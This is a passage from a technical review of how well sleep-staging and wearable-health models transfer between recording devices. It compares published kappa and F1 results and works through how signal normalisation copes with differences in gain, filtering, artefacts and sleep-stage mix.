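Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues (2022), in *U-Sleep's resilience to AASM guidelines*, discovered that a bug in U-Sleep's original code had paired electrodes at random instead of using the recommended derivations its developers had intended. They trained a corrected version on the same public datasets, which contain 19,578 recordings. Both versions scored 72.9 out of 100 when tested on 8,884 nights from a hospital in Bern that were not used to train either version.

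Although the totals are identical, the version trained on random pairs was better at N1 and N3 on the Bern test nights, and worse at wakefulness, N2 and REM.

Training on random electrode pairs may discourage a network from relying on features of a single derivation. In a recording with a fixed reference, slow waves always have the same polarity, so a network can learn to rely on a large deflection in one direction. If the electrodes are swapped in some of the training recordings, inverted waves are also labeled N3. The balance between slow waves and spindles also changes from pair to pair. To keep its training loss low, the network has to use cues that work across all these versions.

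But the study tested a change in *training* derivations, and all of its recordings came from PSG systems, so it provides little evidence about dry electrodes or a headband's noise. The ZMax result also suggests that training on varied derivations isn't enough by itself. Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues used U-Sleep 1.0, which was probably the version trained on random pairs, and its kappa was only 0.57 before fine-tuning.

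Fiorillo and colleagues also asked whether a large, varied group of patients from one hospital could replace data from many centres. The table compares a network trained only on Bern recordings with one trained on the public datasets.

| Training data | Score on public test nights | Score on Bern test nights |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Bern only | 69.9 | 77.6 |

The paper concludes that training on several centres gives better results than training on one. Its comparison is not decisive, because the network trained on public datasets was trained on other nights from the same studies as the public test nights. Each network outperformed the other on nights from its own training sources, by 6.6 points on the public nights and 5.1 on the Bern nights. A model can therefore lose several points between PSG collections even when no wearable is involved. Equipment, patients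 and human scorers all differ between centres, so the loss can't be attributed to any one of them.

### What SleepFM-2's comparison figures mean

SleepFM-2 was pretrained on 235,865 PSG recordings without sleep-stage labels, then tested on two headbands and an ear-EEG system. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* reports a much higher macro F1 for the model than for a comparison model.

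| Target device | People | Comparison model | SleepFM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headband, BOAS dataset | 100 (128 nights) | 0.514 | 0.721 |
| ZMax, Wearanize+ | 100 | 0.463 | 0.645 |
| Ear-EEG, EESM19 dataset | 15 (58 nights) | 0.239 | 0.746 |

The lower figures come from a network with the same design that started from random weights and trained only on recordings from the target device, not from an unadapted PSG model. The gap therefore measures the benefit of pretraining on PSG rather than the accuracy lost by changing devices.

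SleepFM-2 was also adapted to each dataset. Its pretrained part was frozen, but a new readout, the final part that turns the pretrained part's output into sleep stages, was trained on each dataset. Its scores therefore don't measure how well it works on a new dataset without retraining.

The comparison model was especially weak on ear-EEG, probably because 15 people are too few to train such a large network from scratch. Its score of 0.239 is not far above the score of about 0.13 that a model would get by calling every epoch N2 if N2 filled half the night. *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices* (Markov, Elgendi and Menon, 2025), a meta-analysis of 43 studies, lists a much simpler model, a random forest, that scored 0.73 on recordings from 20 people in the same study that SleepFM-2's ear recordings come from. The subsets and methods differ, but pretraining seems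 to have added little to what a simple model could already do with ear-EEG.

On PSG, SleepFM-2 scored between 0.716 and 0.818 across seven collections. Its headband and ear scores are in the lower part of that range, except for the ZMax score, which is below it. This comparison can't show how much the devices lowered the scores, because the PSG collections and the wearable datasets recorded different people. All three wearable datasets contain simultaneous PSG, so running the same procedure on those signals would have given a direct comparison.

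The lower ZMax score could also partly reflect failed recordings. Parry and Briganti found that the signal had dropped out completely in 10% of the Wearanize+ nights, and SleepFM-2's evaluation lists all 100 participants, so it may have included those nights.

### Which stages suffer most?

N1 has the lowest score in nearly every study. The table compares F-measures by stage for four scorers on headbands. Markov and colleagues calculated the figures for Casciola and Rusanen from the published counts of correct and incorrect epochs.

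| Scorer and headband | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZLab, ZMax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DreamentoScorer, ZMax | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Casciola and colleagues, Cognionics | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Rusanen and colleagues, FocusBand | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

N1 is a short transition with no distinctive wave. Scorers recognise it partly by the fading of the alpha rhythm, which is strongest at the back of the head, where most of these headbands have no electrodes. N1 is also rare, so there are few examples to train on. A wearable can still record some of the information needed to identify it. In one study that Markov and colleagues include, the headband also recorded chin muscle activity, and experts who scored the headband's own signals reached a kappa of 0.65 for N1, against 0.32 for the manufacturer's algorithm.

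Models score poorly on N1 even with PSG, so low N1 scores on another device don't show that N1 loses the most accuracy when the device changes. N3 is easier to detect, but its accuracy can still drop on another device. Markov and colleagues found it to be the most reliably detected stage, but most of the scorers in their analysis were built for the device or trained on it. Slow waves are large and easy to detect once a model's cut-off suits the hardware. With a cut-off from another device, a model can label N3 as N2 or the reverse, as happened in more than a third of the affected epochs when Parry and Briganti ran the two scorers on the ZMax.

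REM detection depends more on where the electrodes are. Rusanen's network scored 0.85, probably because it had been trained on an eye channel and the FocusBand's electrodes sit just above the eyes. Casciola's network scored 0.63, and nearly half of the epochs it labelled REM belonged to other stages. Its signals came from higher on the forehead, and Casciola's team had removed everything above 12 Hz, including most of the muscle activity that can help tell wakefulness from REM.

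### The same headband, different scores

Published kappas can differ as much between two studies of one device as between two devices. Markov and colleagues list several examples:

- The Dreem scored 0.73 in 25 mostly healthy people with an average age of 35, and 0.58 in 62 people with an average age of 70, including 12 with Alzheimer's disease.
- The Sleep Profiler, a forehead device, scored 0.68 in 47 people and 0.52 in another study of 14.
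- The Somfit, a forehead patch, scored 0.47 in 27 healthy young adults with its maker's software. With U-Sleep, it scored 0.67 in 106 people with known or suspected sleep apnoea. The meta-analysis doesn't specify whether anyone had adapted U-Sleep to the patch.

These differences of 0.15 to 0.20 are as large as the rough estimate of U-Sleep's loss on the ZMax. They may come from age, illness, software versions or how experts produced the reference labels. For example, a model usually scores higher against the consensus of five experts than against a single expert, because consensus removes some individual mistakes.

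Recording at home doesn't always lower agreement. DreamentoScorer's kappa was 0.72 on the young adults' home nights and 0.64 on nights from a Stockholm laboratory. But only 17 laboratory nights were available for training, compared with 66 home nights, so the amount of data may explain the difference.

The same problem affects comparisons between manufacturers. Robillard (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 for an automatic scorer on the Muse-S headband, with usable data from 47 of 56 adults in a sleep laboratory. ZLab's kappa on the ZMax was lower, at 0.60, but the studies had different sleepers, human scorers and rules for excluding nights, so the difference doesn't show that the Muse-S has better hardware.

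The final table includes only studies with a published score on the target recordings, which leaves out *ezscore-f*.

| Study | Source and target | People or nights | Adaptation to the target | Result | Does it isolate the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues, ZLab | Built for the ZMax | 135 nights | Made for the device | Kappa 0.60 | No change of device |
| Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues, DreamentoScorer | ZMax to ZMax | 135 nights, 43 from one man | Trained on the same datasets | Kappa 0.72 | No change of device |
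| Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues, U-Sleep | PSG to ZMax | 69 nights | None, then fine-tuning | Kappa 0.57, then 0.71 | Partly: same nights before and after, but no PSG score |
| Parry and Briganti, YASA | PSG to ZMax | 74 recordings | None reported | Kappa 0.45 | No: no PSG score for YASA |
| Parry and Briganti, Dreamento | ZMax to ZMax | 74 recordings | None reported | Kappa 0.37 | No change of device; people and scorers differ |
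| Casciola and colleagues | PSG and Cognionics headband, separately | 12 people, one night each | Separate training for each device | Accuracy 77% and 74% | Yes, but without a transfer test |
| Rusanen and colleagues | Clinical eye channel to textile headband | 10 people, one night each | Rescaling, no fine-tuning | Kappa 0.82 with standard electrodes, 0.75 with the headband | Mostly: same nights and recorder, different electrodes and positions |
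| Fiorillo and colleagues | Public PSG to Bern PSG | 8,884 nights | None | 72.9 out of 100 with either set of training derivations | No: the hospital, patients and scorers also change |
| SleepFM-2 | PSG to two headbands and ear-EEG | 100, 100 and 15 people | New readout for each dataset | Macro F1 0.721, 0.645 and 0.746 | No: no PSG score from the same nights |

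## Do models of pulse, movement and heart signals fail in the same way?

Most watches and rings don't record EEG, so models for them use the pulse, movement, or the heart's electrical activity (electrocardiography, or ECG). A model can learn device-specific cut-offs from these signals, as it can from EEG. But the scale of each signal depends on different factors, so a change of device affects each signal differently.

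### What sets the scale of each signal

A PPG sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much of it reaches a detector. The reading, in counts, has a large steady part and a small part, the pulse, that rises and falls with each heartbeat. Neither has a natural unit. A brighter light increases both by the same factor, so dividing the pulse by the steady part cancels the change. With a steady level of 100,000 counts and a pulse of 1,000, the ratio is 1%. At twice the brightness, it is 2,000 / 200,000, still 1%. But if the sensor fits loosely and room light adds 50,000 counts to the steady part, the ratio falls to 1,000 / 150,000, or 0.67%, although the pulse is the same. Some files contain only the pulse, so it can't be divided by the steady part.

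Green light, which most watches use to measure heart rate, doesn't travel as deep into the skin as the red and infrared light of a finger clip, so the two sensors measure different blood vessels and record pulses of different size and shape. Many devices also adjust their brightness or gain automatically during a recording, which adds jumps to the signal that didn't come from the body.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PPG as a Bridge*, built a ring, a wristband and a pair of glasses around the same sensor chip, but still had to set the light's drive current separately for each device. They also had to invert the pulse signals from a phone camera, because the software that extracted them was trained on signals from a clip-on sensor. That sensor measures light passing through the body, and its signal has the opposite polarity to a reflected-light sensor's.

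Accelerometers report in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, so two of them should agree much better than two PPG sensors. They can still differ in gain, offset (a constant error added to every reading) and range. Placement also affects the signal, because a wrist moves more than a waist and turning a watch around reverses the sign of some axes.

To see the effect of range, suppose a sleeper's arm jerks while two devices sample the same axis 100 times a second. The axis points upward, so it reads 1 g at rest.

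| Time | Device with a ±8 g range | Device with a ±2 g range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.0 g | 1.0 g |
| 10 ms | 2.4 g | 2.0 g |
| 20 ms | 3.6 g | 2.0 g |
| 30 ms | 1.8 g | 1.8 g |
| 40 ms | 0.9 g | 0.9 g |

The smaller range lowers the peak by 44% and the average by 21%. Multiplying the readings can't restore the peak, because the ±2 g device would also have recorded a 6 g jerk as 2 g. However, the wider range makes very small movements harder to measure, because with a 12-bit digitiser its steps are about 0.004 g instead of 0.001 g.

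ECG is a voltage, like EEG, and its size and shape depend on where the electrodes are. Lead I, for example, is the voltage at the left arm minus the voltage at the right arm. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, while a handheld device may have one. Filtering can also change the diagnosis. The ST segment, a slow part of each heartbeat's waveform, can shift up or down when the heart muscle is short of blood. A filter that removes everything below about 0.5 Hz can distort this segment while leaving the timing of the beats intact. The filtered recording could then still be good enough to detect an irregular rhythm but give misleading evidence about a heart attack.

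### A collapse to N2 without a change of device

*How Far Can Wearable-Compatible Signals Go?* reports a control experiment that shuffled the sleep-stage labels within each person's recording before training. The resulting model collapsed to predicting N2, the most common stage. If it had still scored well, it must have been using something other than physiology to get the answers. The collapse did not involve a transfer between devices, although an unadapted model might fail in a similar way on a new device.

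The model received laboratory heart, breathing and blood-oxygen signals from 195 people. The shuffled labels were unrelated to these signals, so the model had nothing to learn, and its kappa was −0.003. Its F-measure was 0.60 for N2 and below 0.02 for every other stage. A model that always predicted N2 would get almost the same result. Since N2 made up 42% of the epochs, that model would have a precision of 0.42, a sensitivity of 1 and an F-measure of 0.59 for N2.

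The study does not compare performance before and after retraining, because its watch model was trained on Apple Watch recordings from the start. That model's kappa was 0.255 with heart rate and movement together, 0.270 with heart rate alone, and 0.154 with movement alone, so adding movement to heart rate did not appear to help.

### A pulse model that did fail on new recordings

A real transfer between datasets nearly produced the same collapse. *Combining scEEG and PPG for reliable sleep staging* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on MESA, a large American study of older adults, and ran them on recordings from the Cleveland Family Study. The pulse signal came from finger oximeters, and the EEG came from a single channel. The models classified sleep into four stages, with N1 and N2 combined as light sleep.

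| Input | Kappa on new MESA nights | Kappa on Cleveland nights, unadapted | Kappa on Cleveland nights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.643 | 0.090 | 0.583 |
| EEG | 0.697 | 0.638 | 0.716 |
| Both, combined by a trained network | 0.767 | 0.235 | 0.781 |

Without adaptation, the pulse model still labelled 43% of the Cleveland epochs correctly, although its kappa was close to zero. Wang and colleagues had rescaled each pulse recording by its own mean and standard deviation, so a simple difference in gain can't explain the failure. Different sleepers or scorers aren't enough to explain it either, because the EEG model was tested in the same study population and its kappa fell by only 0.06.

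The cause therefore probably lies in the pulse signal, though not necessarily in the oximeter. The Cleveland participants had an average age of 41, compared with 69 in MESA, and age affects both the shape of the pulse and how much the heart rate varies. The pulse signal may also have been inverted, which this kind of rescaling wouldn't correct. That would be easy to check by flipping the signal and rerunning the model.

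The combined model had the same kind of EEG input as the EEG model, yet its kappa was 0.40 lower on the Cleveland nights. The tests used different numbers of people, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The network had learned to rely on the pulse, and the unfamiliar pulse signal seems to have worsened predictions that the EEG alone could have supported. Including a working sensor can therefore give worse results than leaving it out if its output is unfamiliar to the model.

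Pulse models don't always transfer worse than EEG models. Wang and colleagues also tested 49 people with obesity and severe sleep apnoea. In that group, the unadapted pulse model scored 0.368 and the EEG model 0.334.

Two other results involve some training on the target recordings. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, SleepFM-2 with a new readout trained for wrist PPG reached a macro F1 of 0.531, compared with 0.175 for a network trained from scratch. In the example nights of *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, fine-tuning mainly increased the amount of sleep labelled N3.

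### Calibrating an accelerometer with gravity

Accelerometers can be checked against gravity, a known reference that PPG and EEG lack. When a device is still, the length of its acceleration vector should be 1 g, whichever way the device points. *ActiTect* (Bertram, Ophey and colleagues, 2026) uses this to correct recordings from different wrist devices.

Suppose an axis reads 1.05 g when it points straight up and −0.97 g when it points straight down. If each reading is the true value times a gain plus an offset, then

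gain + offset = 1.05

−gain + offset = −0.97

Adding the two equations gives an offset of 0.04 g, and subtracting them gives a gain of 1.01. A sleeper's wrist rarely points exactly up or down, so the program collects still periods in many positions. It then searches for the gains and offsets that bring the vector's length closest to 1 g in all of them. The method works poorly if the wrist stays in one position, and it can't restore peaks the device has clipped.

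ActiTect is a model for detecting REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams because their muscles don't relax normally during REM sleep. The disorder can precede Parkinson's disease by up to 20 years. ActiTect applies decision trees to features of night-time movement, such as how long bursts of activity last and how much their power varies. People with the disorder had occasional very strong bursts, which a device with a ±2 g range might clip.

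Bertram and colleagues trained the model on 78 people who wore an Axivity AX6 with a ±8 g range. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a random person with the disorder above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was about 0.95 in cross-validation, and 0.86, 0.84 and 0.94 on three other groups, all of whom also wore the AX6. Most of the study's evidence about new patients and clinics therefore comes from the same type of device.

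The only test on other hardware used GENEActiv wrist devices, which 28 sleep-clinic patients wore for one night. Auto-calibration reduced the average error from 13.9 to 1.8 thousandths of g. The GENEActiv devices needed less correction than the AX6 devices that supplied the training data, whose groups started with average errors of 25 to 51 thousandths.

Good calibration didn't ensure accurate sleep estimates. The program's estimates of when sleep began and ended were off by an average of 134 minutes on the GENEActiv, compared with 36 minutes when Bertram and colleagues checked the AX6 against polysomnography. They attribute the tendency to overestimate sleep periods to the difference between lying still and being asleep by EEG. That difference also existed in the AX6 comparison, so it can't fully explain the larger error on the GENEActiv. The GENEActiv patients had various sleep disorders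 and were recorded for one night in a laboratory instead of a week, either of which could have contributed.

Only three of the 28 patients had REM sleep behaviour disorder, one of them mildly. The paper is also inconsistent about how many the model found. According to the results section, it found two of the three, with five false alarms among 23 other patients, but according to the discussion, it found one of the three, with no false alarms. Even if the results section is correct, finding two out of three is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The test shows that the software runs on another device, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the diagnosis transfers.

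### Training on everyday pulse recordings

Clinical PPG usually comes from a finger sensor on someone lying still, while a watch measures the pulse of a person who is walking, typing or driving. In *Pulse-PPG*, Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters by pretraining the same network twice, once on data from smartwatches that 120 people wore in daily life for up to 100 days, and once on clean recordings from 18,210 hospital patients. They then froze each network and trained a simple model on its output for 11 tasks.

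The version trained on everyday recordings did better on 10 of the 11. The largest gap was in estimating heart rate from an Empatica E4 wristband during ordinary activities:

| Method | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on everyday watch recordings | 8.9 |
| Pretrained on hospital recordings | 18.6 |
| Always guessing the average of the training data | 19.3 |

The hospital-trained network was hardly better than guessing, even though the final model had been fitted to wristband data. Movement is a more likely cause than differences in amplitude, since the hospital recordings contained little movement noise. Amplitude alone can't explain the result, because the network rescales each recording at its first step.

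The everyday version was also better at most clinical tasks. Its average error for systolic blood pressure was 13.6 mmHg, compared with 14.6 for the hospital version, and its F1-score for detecting high blood pressure was 0.70, compared with 0.59. The exception was detecting disturbed breathing in sleeping children. Saha and colleagues point out that their volunteers wore the watch only while awake, but the exception may not mean much because neither version did much better than chance on this task.

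The two collections differed in hardware, body site and movement, and the everyday one contained more than four times as many hours of signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the device. But the result wasn't specific to one training method. When Saha and colleagues retrained an older model, PaPaGei, on their watch recordings, its heart-rate error fell from 19.2 to 11.4 beats per minute, although it improved on only 6 of the 11 tasks.

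### Step counts as a common unit

Some models use quantities the device has already calculated, such as step counts, instead of raw signals. A step means the same thing on every device, so differences in gain and sampling rate matter less. But manufacturers' step-counting methods can differ, so two devices may count the same walk differently.

*Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes StepFM, a model pretrained on step counts from wrist-worn ActiGraph devices. The researchers tested it on recordings from a waist-worn ActiGraph, a Fitbit and a ScanWatch. For each device, they trained a new classifier on that device's recordings to predict conditions such as diabetes, stroke and depression, so these tests don't show how an unadapted model would perform.

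The waist test allows the closest comparison with the original device. Across the 19 conditions common to both collections, StepFM's average AUROC was 0.735 on the wrist recordings and 0.684 on the waist recordings. NormWear, a general-purpose model for wearable signals whose pretraining wasn't built around wrist step counts, fell by almost the same amount, from 0.711 to 0.664. The change of position may therefore not explain StepFM's loss. The waist collection came from an earlier survey and may have been harder to classify.

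On the Fitbit, StepFM averaged 0.777 for two outcomes in people with multiple sclerosis, compared with 0.677 for the next-best model. The ScanWatch supplied only hourly totals, so Wu and colleagues had to switch off the part of StepFM that uses minute-by-minute steps. It then scored 0.682, compared with 0.667 for a model designed for coarser data. These figures show that StepFM's pretraining was useful on several devices, but not how much accuracy StepFM lost on the new devices, because the original device has no score for the same outcomes.

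### When leaving out a device hardly matters

The best evidence that a pulse model can work on new hardware comes from a security system. Liu and colleagues designed it so that a phone can confirm its owner is wearing a particular ring, earphone, wristband or pair of glasses. After recognising the owner's face, the phone measures the pulse from the video and compares it with the pulse from the wearable. The model is used only to classify whether both signals come from the same person at the same moment.

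Liu and colleagues tested performance on unfamiliar devices by leaving each wearable out of training in turn, using data from 33 people. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on matching and non-matching pairs, fell most for the earphone, from 96.2% to 95.6%.

This task is much easier to transfer than a diagnosis. The pulse has the same rate everywhere in the body, so two pulse signals recorded at the same time should match even if their sizes and shapes differ. When Liu and colleagues compared signals recorded a minute apart from the same person, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 70.4%, which shows how much the model relies on timing. A diagnostic model has no second signal for comparison and has to interpret the pulse's shape.

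The system also removes much of what differs between devices. It filters every pulse to 0.5–2 Hz, standardises its size and discards badly corrupted stretches. The filter keeps the heart rate but removes finer details of the waveform, which a blood-pressure model might need. Accuracy is calculated only from the remaining stretches. The glasses, whose prototype let in stray light, lost more of their signal than the other wearables did.

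Two features of the test make it less demanding. The ring, wristband and glasses share a sensor chip, so when one was held out, the training data still included two devices with the same chip. The earphone was the only wearable with different electronics, and it had the largest loss. Liu and colleagues also chose the decision threshold that gave the highest accuracy in each evaluation. This would have hidden much of the problem if a new device had shifted the model's scores so that the old threshold no longer worked. In the worked example of EEG amplitudes, moving the threshold restored accuracy completely.

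### From hospital ECG to a single lead

When an ECG model is used on a new device, the leads can change as well as the hardware. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) applies models trained on 12-lead hospital recordings to a handheld device and a chest patch, without retraining them. The handheld AliveCor device approximates lead I, so its signal goes into the model's lead I input. The patch's signal doesn't match any standard lead, and the study tries it in each of the 12 input positions in turn.

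The portable recordings are labelled almost entirely for heart rhythm and extra beats, which depend heavily on timing, and a single lead records timing well. Good results on these recordings would therefore not show that the same models could recognise a heart attack, which may affect only some leads and can appear as a small shift in the ST segment.

The hospital and portable recordings also come from different people, so a drop in performance could be due to the patients as well as the devices. Researchers could measure the effect of missing leads using only the hospital recordings, by running a model first on all 12 leads and then on lead I alone. The patients, electrodes and amplifier would be the same in both runs, so any drop in performance would come from the missing leads.

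## When does normalising the signal fix the problem?

In the worked example of N3 and N2, the model missed 93% of deep-sleep epochs when a device recorded every wave at 0.6 times its usual size. Normalisation fixes that kind of failure without anyone measuring the scale factor, because it expresses each sample relative to the rest of the recording. It does much less to correct other differences between devices, and it can introduce amplitude errors when a recording contains large artefacts.

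### Two formulas and a short proof

The most common method, z-scoring, uses the mean and standard deviation of the recording:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Robust scaling uses the median and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

r = (x − median) / IQR

Suppose the target device records y = gx + o, where g is a constant positive gain and o is a constant offset. The mean of y is g × mean + o and its standard deviation is g × standard deviation. A positive gain also leaves the samples in the same order, so the median and quartiles change in the same way as the mean. Therefore:

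(y − mean of y) / standard deviation of y = g(x − mean) / (g × standard deviation) = z

(y − median of y) / IQR of y = g(x − median) / (g × IQR) = r

Normalising removes both g and o. A unit error is a very large or very small gain, so the same recording stored in volts or microvolts gives the same normalised signal, provided no earlier step has rounded or clipped the values.

The proof depends on three conditions. First, the gain g must be positive. The standard deviation and the IQR are positive even when the signal is upside down, so normalisation doesn't correct the inverted polarity of the ZMax. Second, the gain must stay constant while the program collects its statistics. Third, the statistics must come from the new recording. Normalising with the training set's mean and standard deviation leaves g in the signal, as does using the stored statistics in batch normalisation.

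### Differences that a single factor can't undo

A filter changes some frequencies more than others, so multiplying the whole signal by one factor cannot reverse it. Suppose a recording contains slow activity with a standard deviation of 18 µV and beta activity with a standard deviation of 4 µV. The 18 Hz filter described earlier passes almost all the slow activity but only 46% of the amplitude at 25 Hz, which would leave 1.84 µV of beta activity. Z-scoring divides each signal by its total standard deviation, so the beta activity becomes 4 / 18.4, or 0.22, in the unfiltered signal and 1.84 / 18.1, or 0.10, in the filtered one. Z-scoring therefore restores almost none of the lost beta activity.

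Changing the derivation causes a similar problem. In Salfi and colleagues' mastoid-referenced ZMax recordings, slow waves nearly matched the PSG but spindles were about 16% smaller, so scaling the signal to correct the spindles would make the slow waves too large.

Scaling doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio either, because it changes the noise by the same factor as the signal. Clipped peaks also stay flat. Clipping lowers the standard deviation by removing the largest values, so normalising makes the rest of the signal slightly too large.

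### Five minutes of artefact

The standard deviation is very sensitive to large values. Suppose 99% of the samples in a night have a standard deviation of 20 µV and the other 1%, about five minutes out of eight hours, have a standard deviation of 500 µV because the sleeper was moving or an electrode was loose. With a mean of zero, the overall value is

√(0.99 × 20² + 0.01 × 500²) = √2,896 = 54 µV

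After z-scoring, the clean EEG should have a standard deviation of 1, but here it is 20 / 54, or 0.37. This shrinks the signal more than the gain of 0.6 did in the worked example. A cut-off of 75 µV corresponds to a z-score of 3.75 on a clean night, but on this night a wave would have to reach about 200 µV to get the same score.

The interquartile range (IQR) barely changes, rising about 1%, from 27.0 to 27.3 µV, if both groups of samples follow normal distributions. But robust scaling also has limits. If the electrode were loose for 30% of the night, the IQR would be about 41 µV. If the signal dropped to exactly zero for more than half the night, the IQR would be zero, and the program would have to divide by zero.

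Many programs clip extreme values after scaling. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), which describes a family of general-purpose EEG models, z-scores each channel within a recording and then clips it at ±15. Clipping limits the size of the artefacts that reach the model, but it doesn't correct the scale, because the artefacts have already inflated the standard deviation. Removing artefacts before calculating the mean and standard deviation would avoid this.

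*AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) compared z-scoring with two other methods on a range of brain–computer interface tasks. Z-scoring generally worked best, but dividing by the 95th percentile worked better on data with many outliers. This is consistent with the example above, where the 95th percentile of the absolute values would rise by only about 4%.

### Epoch, night, person or device?

The formulas don't specify which samples to compute the statistics from. Using a wider set of samples preserves more of the real differences in amplitude, but also more of the unwanted ones.

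| Statistics from | Keeps amplitude differences between | Discards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each epoch | Moments within the epoch | The difference in overall size between N2 and N3 | One artefact rescales the whole epoch |
| Each night | Epochs and stages | Differences between people, including those due to age | The scale depends on the mix of stages |
| Each person, over several nights | Stages and nights | Differences between people | Electrode contact can change from night to night |
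| Each device, over many people | Stages, nights and people | Differences between devices | The people who wore each device may differ too |

Scaling each epoch separately removes the most amplitude information. If the EEG has a standard deviation of 15 µV in an N2 epoch and 30 µV in an N3 epoch, both become 1 after scaling. The model can still distinguish the epochs by wave shape and the balance of frequencies, but not by their overall amplitude.

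Scaling each night as a whole keeps the amplitude differences within it but removes those between sleepers. For example, an older person whose slow waves reach only 60 µV has no N3 under the 75 µV rule, but after normalisation their waves can look the same as a young person's 120 µV waves. A model given only the normalised signal may label this sleep N3. That would disagree with the expert's label, though whether it is an error depends on what the user wants to measure.

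Most of the evidence for scaling each person's signal separately comes from outside sleep research. *On The Effects Of Data Normalisation For Domain Adaptation On EEG Data* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which z-scoring by person was better for recognising emotions than the other methods tested. Emotion recognition has no equivalent of sleep scoring's 75 µV rule, so discarding absolute amplitude does less harm there.

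Scaling by device is the only option in the table that targets the device. But if a clinic's headband patients are 30 years older than the people in the training set, the program will treat their smaller waves as part of the device difference and enlarge them.

A program can also scale each channel by its own statistics or use one set for all channels. Unlike joint scaling, separate scaling corrects for a device that weakens the signal only on the left side, but it also removes real differences between left and right. Bomatter and Gouk point out that these differences, like overall amplitude, can be clinically relevant. For example, a stroke or injury on one side of the brain can reduce the EEG's amplitude on that side.

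### Nights with little deep sleep

When a program scales by night, the sleep itself affects the scale. Suppose the EEG has a standard deviation of 30 µV in N3 and 15 µV the rest of the time. If N3 fills 25% of the night, the overall standard deviation is

√(0.25 × 30² + 0.75 × 15²) = 19.8 µV

If N3 fills only 5% of the second night, the divisor is 16.1 µV. Identical N3 epochs then have a normalised size of 1.51 on the first night and 1.86 on the second, and any other signal is also 23% larger on the second night than the same signal on the first. On a night with no N3 at all, light sleep would be 32% larger than on the first night. A model with a fixed cut-off would therefore tend to overestimate deep sleep in the people who have the least of it.

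Robust scaling reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The IQRs of the two nights are about 23.4 and 20.8 µV, a difference of 13%. A recording cut short by a flat battery has the opposite problem because it contains too much N3, so the scale is too large and every wave comes out too small.

### Scaling during the night

A program that works live can't use whole-night statistics. It can use raw amplitudes instead, as the live version of *ezscore-f* does, or estimate the scale as the night goes on.

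*EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a review of general-purpose EEG models, recommends exponential moving averages for live use, because they need no statistics from the whole recording and can follow slow drift. After each epoch, the program updates its estimate:

new variance = (1 − α) × old variance + α × variance of the latest epoch

It updates the mean in the same way. The constant α sets how quickly older data lose influence on the estimate. Suppose the estimate has settled at 15 µV in light sleep when the sleeper enters N3, where the standard deviation is 30 µV. The first N3 epoch has a normalised size of about 2. With α at 0.1, the estimate reaches 28.6 µV after ten minutes, and the normalised size of N3 epochs falls to 1.05. That is about the size light sleep had before, so normalising has removed the increase that marked deep sleep.

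With α at 0.005, the estimate is only 17.0 µV after ten minutes and N3 epochs still measure 1.76. But the estimate takes over an hour to halve an error in the starting variance, so a wrong guess for a new device would distort the normalised signal for much of the first part of the night, when most deep sleep occurs.

Measuring the signal for a short calibration period, say the first ten minutes, and keeping that scale all night avoids the drift. But the wearer is normally awake then, and blinks are large on forehead electrodes, so the scale may be too big for sleep. Contact can also change as dry electrodes settle or the skin gets sweaty. Statistics from an earlier night with the same person and device would probably be a better starting point, if the headband goes back on in the same position.

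Developers need to use the same normalisation method in training and deployment. A model trained on signals scaled by whole-night statistics learns cut-offs for that scale, but a ten-minute calibration produces a different scale.

### What three sleep-staging programs do

U-Sleep, YASA and the Greifswald Sleep Stage Classifier all accept recordings from hardware their developers never saw, but they treat amplitude differently.

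*U-Sleep* (Perslev, Darkner and colleagues, 2021) states that its network makes no assumptions about the recording hardware. According to Fiorillo and colleagues, U-Sleep resamples each channel to 128 Hz, scales it for each subject to a median of 0 and an interquartile range (IQR) of 1, and clips values more than 20 IQRs from the median. If the IQR is 27 µV, the limit is 540 µV, high enough to leave slow waves intact. U-Sleep doesn't filter the signal, so mains hum from an unfiltered device reaches the network and, if strong, also increases the IQR.

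If Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues used this standard preparation, the scaling would have removed any constant difference in signal size, so the headband's smaller signal can't explain U-Sleep's low kappa on the ZMax before fine-tuning.

YASA uses both normalised and unnormalised features. *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging* (Vallat and Walker, 2021) describes filtering the signal to 0.4–30 Hz and calculating a set of features for each epoch. The program keeps these features in their original units and also makes two smoothed copies, one averaged over the 7.5 minutes around the epoch and one over the previous two minutes. It z-scores the copies across the night. The decision trees receive all three versions. Vallat and Walker kept the originals partly so that the trees could compare absolute values between people.

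The trees rely heavily on those absolute values. The absolute power of the eye channel is the most important feature, and the absolute power of the EEG is also near the top. Vallat and Walker warn that YASA may fail if the input isn't in microvolts or has been z-scored. Z-scoring a signal with a standard deviation of 20 µV reduces the standard deviation to 1, which YASA treats as 1 µV, so the absolute power falls by 26 dB. A user who normalises a headband recording as a precaution could therefore cause a much larger error than the headband did.

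Parry and Briganti found that YASA often labelled N3 as N2 on the ZMax, which also fits its dependence on absolute power. A smaller signal should cause errors in that direction, but they didn't test whether enlarging it would help.

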